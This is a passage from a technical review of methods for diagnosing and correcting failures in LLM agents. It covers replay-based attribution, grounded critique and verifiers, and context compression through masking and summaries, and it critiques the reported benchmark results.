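*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a diagnosis on new tasks instead of going back to the failed run. These sibling tasks keep the condition suspected of triggering the error and change the rest. For example, an agent might analyze a spreadsheet and calculate the right total, but stop without saving the required report. If the diagnosis is that the agent forgets to deliver a file once it finishes the calculation, a sibling task might ask for a database query whose result has to go into a different kind of file. The same agent tries the new task, and a language model judges whether it made the same mistake.

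When there are at least three siblings, the method classifies an error as the agent's own behavior if it recurs in at least two thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs. Recurrence rates in between count as weak evidence. Huang, Ma and colleagues collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 combinations of models and agent programs, and grouped them into 536 descriptions of shared errors. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. These rates show that the descriptions fit the failures, but not that the proposed causes are right.

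The rule for recurrence is also fairly lenient. The agent tries each task three times, and the task counts if the error recurs at least once. An error that appears in 30% of attempts would therefore appear in about 66% of tasks, and with three siblings it would reach the two-thirds threshold about 73% of the time. All the siblings contain the suspected trigger, so a recurring error could be one the agent makes with or without it. Running tasks without the trigger would test this. Still, the method needs only fresh environments and can find errors worth fixing in an agent used on many similar tasks, though it is less useful for explaining why one particular run failed.

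### Checking that the replay is faithful

A replay can give a wrong answer if the restored state differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested for such differences in AgentCE-Bench, the grid-filling environment from the Salesforce experiments. They used a scripted agent with no language model, so any difference had to come from the environment, and set tools to fail at random on 5% or 20% of calls. They saved 24 states and compared hashes, short codes computed from the saved data, to confirm each restored state was identical to its original.

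The restored runs nevertheless diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one. The program decides which tool calls fail by reading from a stream of random numbers, and the snapshot had not saved the program's position in that stream. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong position, so a test that only compared copies would have missed the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, none of the 24 states diverged.

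The final grade was the same in every case because the scripted agent retried each call until it worked. The experiment therefore shows that a common check can miss a difference, but it does not show that such differences have misled anyone about a real planner.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard of evidence based on these problems. To claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure, researchers should restore the state, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue, or use a less demanding method that has been validated against such tests. In either case, they should report how closely unedited restored runs match the live run. If the runs can't match exactly, they should at least succeed at similar rates, within a margin fixed in advance. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro all lack such a measurement.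 ReplayRCA comes closer, because it repeats every recorded action and checks that each observation is identical before it changes anything.

Repeating a call to a model through a commercial API may not reproduce the same output exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to one such model with identical text and random seed, and none returned the same answer. On a model they ran themselves, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four calls is a very small sample, but the mismatches are a reason to compare success rates over several continuations when the model is hosted elsewhere.

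### Replay during a live run

Replay is much harder for a planner that is still working on its task. The planner needs a way to tell whether a continuation succeeded, and it often has none at that point. It also needs to undo its actions. A program can restore a folder or a test database, but it can't unsend an email, and a website may respond differently the second time. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a Wikipedia request failed because the site was limiting requests, although it had worked in the original run.

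Answering old calls from a recording avoids repeating them, but it also skips any changes they made. If the recording contains a successful write to a database and the replay only returns the stored confirmation, the database never receives the write. The agent then continues as if it had, the same mismatch that lowered completion rates in the Salesforce experiments. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this limit but didn't exclude the runs it might affect.

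Testing every step would take too much computation. For a run of 156 steps, the LongRCA average, five changed and five unchanged continuations from each step would take about 122,000 further steps, equivalent to 785 complete runs, if every continuation ran to the original length. Testing only five suspects, spread evenly through the run, would still take about 25 runs' worth of steps. A good method for searching the record is therefore useful even when replay is available, because it can narrow the test to a few steps.

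A live supervisor can't replay the run to test its judgment before acting. Canale and Soulis tested this setting by showing models each run as it unfolded and letting them replace one action just before an irreversible step. Replay was used only afterwards, to score the choice. On the 62 failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's gain fell from 45.2 points when it diagnosed the finished run to 30.6 when it supervised live. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and have the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

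Some planners could run these tests as they work. A coding agent in an isolated container can copy its files, try a correction in the copy and run the test suite without affecting anything outside the container. The travel run in LongRCA used a simulated environment, so researchers could in principle restore it to step 73, correct all five room-price notes and see whether the agents find a trip within the budget.

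## Feedback from outside the planner

A planner can rarely replay its past mid-run, but it can often run a test, query a simulator or look at the screen again. Grounded critique is feedback based on this kind of evidence, which the planner didn't write. In one set of tests on four kinds of puzzle, GPT-4 solved more of every kind when a program checked its answers, but fewer of three kinds when it checked them itself. But a check can only catch the errors it tests for, and a plan can pass every check on its individual steps and still fail.

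### What makes a critique grounded

Whether feedback is grounded depends on where its evidence comes from, so a second opinion isn't necessarily grounded. In the travel run, a separate verifier approved the budget, but it relied on the lodging agent's note, so its approval added no evidence about the room price. A planner can also get grounded feedback by itself, for example by running a test suite, whose result depends on the code and not on what the planner believes about it.

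Grounded feedback can also address the wrong question, as when the stored room price was confirmed in the same run. The table lists the main sources of feedback, starting with those that can establish the most.

| Source | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan verifier | Whether a whole plan follows the rules and reaches the stated goal | Errors in the rules or the goal |
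| Test suite | Whether a program works in the tested cases | Everything the tests don't cover |
| Simulator step | Whether an action is possible and what it changes | Whether the action helps |
| Action preconditions | Which unmet condition blocked an action, and which earlier action broke it | Conditions that nobody wrote down |
| Another model with a fresh observation | What the scene or screen probably shows | Anything out of view or misread |

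### GPT-4 as its own verifier

A verifier is sound if every answer it accepts is correct. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) compared sound verifiers with GPT-4 on four kinds of problems, using 100 of each. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24. Graph coloring requires coloring points so that no two connected points have the same color. Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle from the self-critique experiments. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its actions and conditions renamed; for example, one action is called "succumb".

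A short program can check any answer to these problems exactly. For the two planning puzzles, it follows the actions in order, tests whether each one is possible, and checks that the last one reaches the goal. GPT-4 proposed an answer, and either GPT-4 or the program judged it. After a rejection, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The last two rows of the table show a simpler method that repeatedly sends GPT-4 the original prompt, without feedback or earlier attempts, until the program accepts an answer.

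| Method | Game of 24 (%) | Graph coloring (%) | Blocksworld (%) | Mystery Blocksworld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, unchecked | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as verifier | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Program, 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Program, 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

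False rejections caused the worst losses. In a separate test of its judgments, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In the full loop, it would discard a correct answer, continue with worse ones and run out of rounds. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones. Checking its own work there raised its success rate from 40% to 55%.

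GPT-4's explanations were also unreliable. In about half of 500 test colorings, its critique mentioned a connection that didn't exist in the graph. On the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason before judging, its accuracy as a verifier of the Game of 24 rose from 87% to 99%. The loop then solved 32% of those problems, close to the 38% it solved with the program as verifier. On the other three kinds of problem, the success rate changed by at most five percentage points. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably check these puzzles much better. But GPT-6 judges still made false rejections in the small decoy test.

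### How much the verifier has to tell the model

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little. On graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, listing the errors worked no better than telling GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong. Fresh attempts from the original prompt kept most of the gains, and with 25 attempts they beat every kind of feedback on three of the four problems. They also use far fewer tokens per attempt because the prompt doesn't grow.

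Blocksworld is an exception that deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Feedback that named the first faulty action raised success from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. Of the problems with readable names, Blocksworld is the most like an agent's run, because each action changes what is possible next.

The fresh attempts also show that a verifier's ability to recognize a correct answer doesn't help when the model never produces one. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on every Blocksworld puzzle, 15 independent attempts would solve 99.9% of them. They solved 68%, so GPT-4 must have kept failing on the same puzzles. It needed some help to produce a correct answer to those.

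### Reports on a robot's skills

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the content of the feedback mattered a great deal. A coding agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote programs that control a simulated robot. It ran each program on four training layouts, read a report on what happened, and edited the program, up to five times. The final score was the program's success on ten new layouts. For each task, all versions of the experiment started from the same program and the same recorded runs, so the reports were the only planned difference.

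The per-episode report describes the scene at the start and end of a run. The per-motion report describes the result of every robot movement. The per-skill report covers each named step of the program, including steps that involve no movement, such as locating an object with the camera.

| Task | Starting program, no report (%) | Per episode (%) | Per motion (%) | Per skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
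| Hang a wrench | 0 | 7 | 45 | 90 |
| Drop syringes in a box | 0 | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Fit a gear | 0 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Insert a USB-C plug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Route a cable | 17 | 17 | 0 | 27 |
| Average | 3 | 25 | 36 | 52 |

In the wrench task, the agent with per-episode reports kept blaming the final reach and rewriting that part of the program. The error came earlier, when the program wrongly estimated the position of the ring at the end of the wrench. The per-skill report included the values that each step returned, so the agent could see the bad estimate. The per-motion report omitted the estimate because estimating a position involves no movement. Agents with finer or skill-based reports also tended to edit skills further upstream of the visible failure.

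The per-skill report wasn't always the best. On the syringe task, it scored 50% and the per-episode report scored 90%, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain by noting that a syringe lying across the opening already shows what went wrong. On the gear task, the per-motion report was ahead by ten points, but such differences may be luck. The feedback experiments had 200 runs in total, but only four or five for each combination of task and report, and a gear program usually works on all ten layouts or on none. More than half of the per-skill report's average lead over the per-motion report comes from the wrench task.

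The form of the information mattered too. Average success was 30% when the per-skill report gave positions in room coordinates, 40% when it also gave positions relative to the objects, and 52% when it also named the relevant parts, such as the ring. In principle, the agent could have worked out the relative positions from the room coordinates, but it often failed to.

### Why the two studies differ

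In these studies, longer feedback wasn't necessarily better. Across eight kinds of robot report, report length correlated only weakly with success (rank correlation 0.24). A report of about 18,000 characters that gave object positions but no contacts or relations led to 11% success, while a 3,000-character report of outcomes and error messages led to 19%.

These experiments varied different things, however. GPT-4 could have found the badly colored connections listed in its feedback by checking its own answer against the graph. The robot's estimate of the ring's position was new evidence that the agent couldn't have recovered from the final scene. The cause of a robot's failure can also lie several steps before the symptom, whereas in graph coloring the bad connection is the error. A similar gap between cause and symptom could explain why naming an error helped so much on Blocksworld, where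 the order of actions matters.

Guessing was also more likely to work on the puzzles than on the robot tasks. Given 15 fresh attempts at each Blocksworld puzzle, GPT-4 found a correct answer to 68% of them, so the verifier often had something to accept. The starting robot programs failed completely on four of the five tasks. An agent starting with such programs has to learn what to change, although Chen, Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether writing fresh programs would have worked as well.

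The models are also about three years apart, and models differ in how well they use feedback. In another part of the robotics study, four setups with access to human-written skills started at 43 to 45% success. After two rounds of the same kind of feedback, Claude Opus 5 reached 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64%, but GPT-6 Astra reached only 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 only 46%. Some of the difference between the studies may therefore come from GPT-4's limited ability to act on a correction. Repeating the puzzle experiments with a current model would help test this.

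### Acting step by step in a simulator

If naming a faulty action helps on Blocksworld, checking every action as the model takes it might help more. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, chose one action at a time, and a simulator reported whether the action was possible, what the new state was, and whether the model had reached the goal. The model could also list the possible actions or start over.

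For comparison, the same model also wrote complete plans, which a program checked. If a plan was invalid, the model started again without feedback, much like the fresh attempts in the GPT-4 study. Each method had three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld problems. The step-by-step method solved 66.7% and the complete-plan method 63.7%, a difference of three problems. A classical planning program solved 85.3%. The step-by-step method used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution as the complete-plan method, and each method ran only once per problem, so there is little evidence that the step-by-step method is better.

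Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to "self-assessed" feedback, but the feedback was only partly self-assessed. The simulator established that an action was possible and what it changed, while the model had to judge for itself whether the action brought the goal any closer. It sometimes judged badly. On six problems, it decided that no solution existed and stopped early, although the complete-plan method solved four of them.

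Checking each step in this simulator catches impossible actions immediately but doesn't catch moves that are legal but unhelpful. Such moves resemble the misleading links in the knowledge-graph experiments, which looked reasonable when the agent chose them. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, but they haven't tested this idea.

### From a failed action back to its cause

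When an action fails, a planner can use the action's preconditions to trace the failure to an earlier step. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *SDA-PLANNER* on this idea for household tasks. The system keeps a graph that links each type of action to the states it requires and the states it changes. For instance, to pick up an object, the agent must be near it and have an empty hand, and afterwards that hand is full.

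If an action fails, the system checks these requirements against the actions carried out so far. If they all hold, it assumes that the environment differs from what the plan expected, and it plans new steps from the current point. If one doesn't hold, it looks for the latest step that broke it:

t_source = max{t < t_error : s(t − 1) = v and s(t) ≠ v}.

Here, t_error is the failed step, s is the state in question (such as what the hand is holding), and v is the value the action needs. If no such step exists, the system goes back to step 1.

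In Shen and colleagues' example, the agent fails to pick up a tomato at step 7 because it is still holding a pan it picked up at step 3, which makes step 3 the source of the failure. The system rebuilds steps 2 to 8, because step 2 only took the agent to the pan and step 8 involves the same objects. The agent closes the fridge and puts down the pan, which partly restores the earlier situation, and then carries out the new steps. To find these steps, the system searches for sequences in which every precondition holds, and a language model chooses among them.

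If the graph is correct and the earlier actions had their expected effects, this procedure reliably finds the step that broke the condition. But that step may not have been a mistake. The agent may have needed the pan, and the error may have been failing to put it down before reaching for the tomato. This matters for a benchmark that requires a single step number, but less for the repair, because the rebuilt part of the plan covers both possibilities.

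With GPT-4o-mini on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, SDA-Planner completed an average of 41.27% of tasks. A planner that only replanned from the current step completed 35.66%. A planner that started over after each error completed 39.31%, but the researchers reset the environment for it by hand, which wouldn't be possible in a real home. SDA-Planner's lead over the planner that started over is small, about 11 of roughly 530 tasks, judging by the percentages.

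The method also relies only partly on real evidence. The failed action was observed, but a language model may write the preconditions, and a missing precondition could lead the search to the wrong step. The system also infers earlier states from the actions the agent carried out and their expected effects. If an action appeared to succeed but did nothing, the inferred state would be wrong. A false receipt misled the agents in the Salesforce study in a similar way.

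### Another model looking at the screen

Most websites and desktop programs have no list of preconditions, so a critic has to judge from what it can see. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents HIVIG, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. An action usually includes a description, such as "click on the Sales menu", and the screen coordinates of the click. HIVIG draws a red X at those coordinates, and the critic, a trained 8-billion-parameter model, checks what is under the X. If the action looks wrong, the critic explains why and the agent revises it.

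In one case, the agent described a click on the Sales menu but gave the coordinates of the Catalog icon next to it. An earlier critic, GUI-Critic-R1, relied on the description and approved the click. HIVIG's critic detected that the X marking the click was on the wrong icon. To discourage reliance on the agent's description, Lee and colleagues hid it in 30% of the training examples. They also based the training explanations on screenshots of what each action did. When the model that wrote the explanations had to predict these results instead, success on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%.

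HIVIG also keeps a short summary of what the agent has achieved. The critic updates it after each action by comparing the screenshots from before and after. For example, the summary can record that the agent opened the Downloads folder and found a subfolder empty, or that an action had no effect.

A history of earlier results helped in a map task where the agent tried to open a route planner but clicked in the wrong place, and nothing happened. GUI-Critic-R1, which had no such history, judged the click correct, and the agent repeated it. With HIVIG, the history showed that the click had failed, so the agent tried something else. A critic that sees only the current screen may approve a useless action every time the agent proposes it.

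Across web, phone and desktop tasks, HIVIG raised the average success rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 41.4% to 50.4%, while GUI-Critic-R1 lowered it to 36.1%. On the web tasks, success rose from 30.5% to 35.1% with HIVIG's action check alone, 42.9% with its history alone, and 45.5% with both, so most of the gain came from telling the agent what had already happened. Adding the check to the history solved only about four more of the 154 web tasks, and each configuration had a single run. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent, the full system increased the average time per step on web tasks from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

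A critic can also look at the scene after an action. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes HoloMind, a household agent whose critic uses new camera views to decide whether to continue, adjust the current step or send the problem back to the planner. If the agent can't see an apple it should pick up, the critic first tells it to turn, and asks for a new plan only if the apple is still missing. Without the critic, the share of goals completed fell from 51.2% to 29.2%, and the average number of object interactions rose from about 29 to 222. But removing the critic also removed its instructions to adjust and replan, so the test doesn't show how accurate the critic's judgments were. Even the best version, with GPT-5, completed every goal in only 16% of tasks.

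### Missing verifiers and wrong goals

Many of these results depend on information that a deployed planner wouldn't have. The robot reports used exact object positions from the simulator, while a real robot would have to estimate them, possibly with the same faulty perception that caused the failure. Programs can check puzzles because somebody has written down the complete rules and the goal, but few written reports or research answers come with a program that can check them.

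Another model used as the critic may make the same mistakes as the planner. If a planner misses 20% of its errors and an independent critic also misses 20%, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the full 20% get through. When Zhu, Guo and colleagues tested their system without its critic, the critic they removed had used the same model as the planner, Qwen3-VL-32B. New camera images can correct a false belief about where an object is, but they may not help if both copies of the model misread them in the same way.

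A correct local check can also hide a failure to reach the goal. According to the report from an early run of the robotics study, the USB-C plug was seated in its port and only 0.2 mm off center. The run scored zero because the gripper was still holding the plug, and the task required the robot to let go and move away. The reports didn't include this rule. After Chen, Zhu and colleagues added it to the agent's instructions, the next four training runs all succeeded.

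In the travel run, a program could have caught the overspend by calculating the final itinerary's cost from the original nightly prices, but the total wouldn't have shown which step was wrong. Comparing each stored price with the database entry, including its unit, would have exposed the error at step 73, before the planner divided up the remaining money. But someone would have needed to realize beforehand that a saved note needed this check.

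## Replacing the history with a shorter state

Feedback from outside the planner still goes into a record that grows with every step. Agent programs therefore shorten what the planner sees, usually by hiding old tool outputs or by replacing old steps with a summary. On software tasks, both methods cut costs by about half, and agents mostly solved as many problems as before. But a summary also contains the summarizer's own plans and interpretations. In 22 of 35 failed runs in one study, the agent failed by acting on a summary entry that no tool output supported.

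### Hiding old observations

Suppose each step of a run adds 200 tokens of reasoning and actions and 1,000 tokens of observations. After 150 steps, the full history contains 150 × 1,200 = 180,000 tokens. If the program hides all but the last ten observations, the history shrinks to 150 × 200 + 10 × 1,000 = 40,000 tokens. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that observations make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a program for software repair.

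The method is called observation masking. At turn t, with a window of M turns, the planner sees each earlier observation oᵢ as

- a short placeholder, such as a note that the program omitted eight lines, if i < t − M;
- the original text, if i ≥ t − M.

Lindenbauer and colleagues used M = 10. The planner's own reasoning and actions all stay in the context.

Masking is poorly suited to failure attribution because it keeps what the model wrote and hides the evidence the model was responding to. In the travel run, the note "$317 for 2 nights" would stay visible as part of a tool call, while the search result, which gave no unit, would soon disappear. The planner could repeat the search, but it would first need a reason to doubt the note.

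### Periodic summaries

For comparison, Lindenbauer and colleagues had a language model summarize old turns. Once 31 turns have accumulated since the last summary, their program summarizes the oldest 21 together with the previous summary and leaves the latest ten unchanged. In the invented example, with a summary of 2,000 tokens, the context would vary between 14,000 and about 39,000 tokens however long the run, whereas under masking it would keep growing and reach 210,000 tokens after 1,000 steps.

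The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
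| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five setups, and summaries never solved clearly more problems than masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that shortening the context doesn't significantly reduce the solve rate, but the last row is an exception. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's solve rate fell four points under masking and nine under summaries, both statistically significant drops. All these models date from 2025, so it is unclear whether current models would lose as much.

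Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. If so, summaries would also make it harder for a planner to notice its own mistakes. But turn counts are only indirect evidence of this, and for Qwen3-32B without thinking, masking lengthened the runs instead.

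The right window also depends on the agent program. OpenHands, another coding agent, did badly with a window of ten but well with 58. Lindenbauer and colleagues think this is because OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, whereas SWE-agent deletes retries caused by syntax errors. They also combined the methods by masking from the start and summarizing only after many turns had accumulated. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

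### Summaries organized by subgoal

Summarizing the history on a fixed schedule can split a subtask partway through. *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead summarizes after each subgoal. The model states a subgoal, acts until it judges the subgoal complete, and then replaces those steps with a short summary of the result, including whether it achieved the subgoal. The steps for the current subgoal stay in full. With GPT-4 Turbo on five sets of puzzles and games, average success rose from 21% to 42%, and the context shrank by 35%.

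The model can also ask for the full steps of an earlier subgoal. Hu and colleagues included this option partly because finding the cause of a failed subgoal requires details that a summary omits. Without this option, the success rate fell by ten percentage points. The success rates for individual task sets are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the sets were small and the ten-point figure is imprecise.

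Keeping the original steps available is probably the most useful part of the design for failure attribution. But the model has to pick out the faulty subgoal before it can retrieve the right steps. In the travel run, finding a room would have looked like a completed subgoal, and nothing would have prompted the model to check it again.

### Learning what to keep

Summaries written from general instructions can omit details that matter in a particular environment, such as a parameter that a tool requires. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model improve the instructions. An agent attempts each training task with its full history and again with a compressed one. For tasks where the agent succeeds only with the full history, the model compares the two contexts and describes what the compressed one lacks. It uses these descriptions to revise the instructions. In a second round,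 the model identifies the information the agent used in successful compressed runs and revises the instructions to produce shorter summaries that keep this information.

GPT-4.1 completed 56.0% of AppWorld tasks with the full history and 43.5% with summaries written under general instructions. Revising the instructions raised success to 51.2% after one round and 56.5% after two, while the largest context in a run was about a quarter shorter than with the full history. After the second round, success on the hard tasks was 30.2%, compared with 39.7% with the full history, but gains on the easier tasks offset this loss in the average.

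ACON relies on a kind of failure attribution. If a run fails with compression but succeeds without it, ACON treats compression as the cause. One pair of runs can't establish this, since agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The comparison also seems to matter little. Success after the first round was 51.2% with the comparison and 50.6% when Kang and colleagues revised the instructions from failed runs alone, a difference of one task in 168.

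Training the summarizer is another option, but it takes more resources. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first tested different summarizers with the same coding agent, and success on 200 SWE-bench Verified problems ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then used reinforcement learning to train one model both to act and to summarize, rewarding it only for completing the task correctly.

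Here too, the credit assignment problem appears. Summaries divide a run into segments, and a simple implementation would place the final reward at the end of each one. A summary written early in the run would then look as if it had led directly to the outcome. CompactionRL multiplies the estimated credit for each segment by

(γλ)ᴺ,

where N is the number of trained tokens that come after the segment and γλ is a discount slightly below 1. If γλ is 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens follow, the credit shrinks to about 37% of its original size.

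Training raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 59.8% to 66.4% on the software problems and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When the researchers trained the model on compacted runs but left the summaries out of the training, it reached 64.5% on the software problems and 21.7% on Terminal-Bench. So most of the gain on software came from practice at working with summaries, while most of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from learning to write them. This split is rough because each score is an average of three evaluation runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.8 points. Training also made the summaries longer and more detailed.

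### What agents do after a summary

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), Min, Wu and colleagues measured what happens immediately after compaction. They used AppWorld, where an agent can go back and look up almost any detail missing from a summary. MiniMax-M3 was both agent and summarizer, and the summary procedure came from OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent.

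The researchers restored the environment at 590 points where compaction had occurred. From each point, they let the agent take up to five actions with the context from before compaction, and up to five with the new summary. The earlier context contained any previous summary and the steps not yet compressed. They ran 4,640 continuations in all.

On the first action after compaction, the summary led to about 11 more blocked calls and about three more repeated calls per 100 continuations. The increase in repeated calls grew on the second action, and both kinds of call remained more frequent through all five actions. Some of the repeated calls may have been sensible checks of a doubtful summary, but this measure counts every such check as a fault.

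To test the influence of recent steps, Min and colleagues sampled 24 possible next actions under several versions of the context and measured how much the choices differed from those made with the full history. A score of 0 means the same distribution of actions, and 1 means no overlap.

| Context | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Previous summary and recent steps in full | 0.149 |
| Updated summary that covers the recent steps | 0.233 |
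| Previous summary, recent steps left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the recent steps increased the difference by 0.140, and summarizing them instead recovered 0.056 of that, so by this measure the summary preserved only about 40% of their effect. Failed calls and changes of plan are usually among the recent steps when compaction happens, so they may have too little influence on what the agent does afterward.

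Agents with summaries also had trouble stopping. The researchers sampled the agent's next action at the final decision of each run, with a budget of about 2,000 tokens. The agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% when the program dropped the oldest turns. This matches the longer runs in the software experiments, though it isn't clear that the cause is the same.

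The same replay procedure can improve the summary instructions. At each of 12 compaction points, Min and colleagues generated three summaries and scored each by the extra blocked or repeated actions it caused. They then gave a model the best and worst summary from each point and had it rewrite the instructions. Success on AppWorld rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% for the full history. In the same test, the success rate with ACON's instructions was about 62%. Starting both continuations from the same state isolates the effect of one summary much better than comparing two complete runs, which may differ for many other reasons.

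This is a preliminary study of one benchmark, with small context budgets that forced frequent compaction. The measure also misses errors that don't produce a blocked or repeated call, such as a false room price.

### Summary entries with no source

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, looked for errors of that kind. They collected 29 sets of summary instructions from current agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. A summarizer following such instructions has to write things that were never in the environment's output.

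They then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna had written on AppWorld under OpenClaw's instructions. An automatic judge marked an entry as unsupported if it found no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the entries that listed exact identifiers were unsupported, compared with 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open tasks and 86.1% of pending user requests. These shares are upper limits because the judge tends to miss real sources. Most unsupported decisions and open tasks didn't carry over to the next summary, but the summarizer kept adding new ones, and each new summary contained about four.

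Min and Chen set aside nine of the 44 failed runs because the benchmark's own solution mistakenly compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. In 29 of the other 35, the action that failed the task carried out an entry in the summary. The tool outputs gave no support for 22 of these entries, contradicted three, and supported four. The remaining six failures were unrelated to the summary.

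In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the right change was to set meditation to no. The summary misstated the request as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line.

The 83% figure (29 of 35) is weaker evidence than it may appear, mainly because the analysis leaves out the successful runs, where most actions may also have followed a summary entry. Language models did the tracing, although a second round agreed with the first on whether each failing action followed an entry. One group of similar tasks supplied nine of the 35 failures. In a separate check, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, nearly the same as the 92.2% of supported ones. In the meditation task, one of the three runs succeeded despite having the same entry in its summary.

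The proposed remedy gives better evidence that unsupported entries do harm. After each compaction, a program splits the summary into entries and retrieves related passages from the tool outputs. A small judge model, Jev, estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The program deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks, and the third column shows results with the summarizer itself as the judge.

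| Tasks and model | Original summary (%) | Pruned by Jev (%) | Pruned by the summarizer (%) | Full history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 73.8 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 73.7 | 60.0 | 75.8 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 70.5 | 72.6 |

Pruning with Jev helped in every setting, though the smallest gain was only two tasks out of 95. Letting the summarizer judge its own entries hurt performance in three of the four settings. The summarizer was also less consistent, changing its answer on 8.6% of entries when the researchers repeated the same requests, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

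Because the judge checks only for a source, it keeps an entry that draws a wrong conclusion from a real observation. It would probably keep the lodging agent's note, since the $317 figure came from the search result. Pruning can also remove useful entries. On one task it deleted a correct reminder to message only newly registered people, and MiniMax-M3 then failed two of three runs. In both benchmarks, the original request stays visible, so the agent can work out deleted tasks again. That may not be possible in a long conversation with many requests.

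### How a misdiagnosis becomes permanent

Each new summary depends on the previous summary and the steps since then:

Mₜ = C(Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ),

where C is the summarizer, Mₜ is the new summary and Hₜ is the part of the history it replaces. If the planner misreads a failure during Hₜ and the summary repeats that reading, the observations that could correct it are missing from everything the planner sees later, unless they were among the last few turns. The diagnosis started as one guess among the evidence, and now it is the only account left.

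In one coding run from CompactionRL's evaluation, a test failed because of a database problem, and a later test run succeeded. The summary gave the old failure as the current status, so the agent, which hadn't been trained with compaction, went on debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. Li, Hou and colleagues also found summaries that recorded a real test failure with the wrong cause, and others that declared the task complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated a stated requirement.

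Compaction training helped less with preserving failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches than with other parts of the summary. Claude Opus 5 rated summaries from 79 runs on a scale from 0 to 5. The score for preserving failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches was 3.38 without the training and 3.48 with it, while the score for preserving the task's requirements was 3.67 without it and 4.00 with it.

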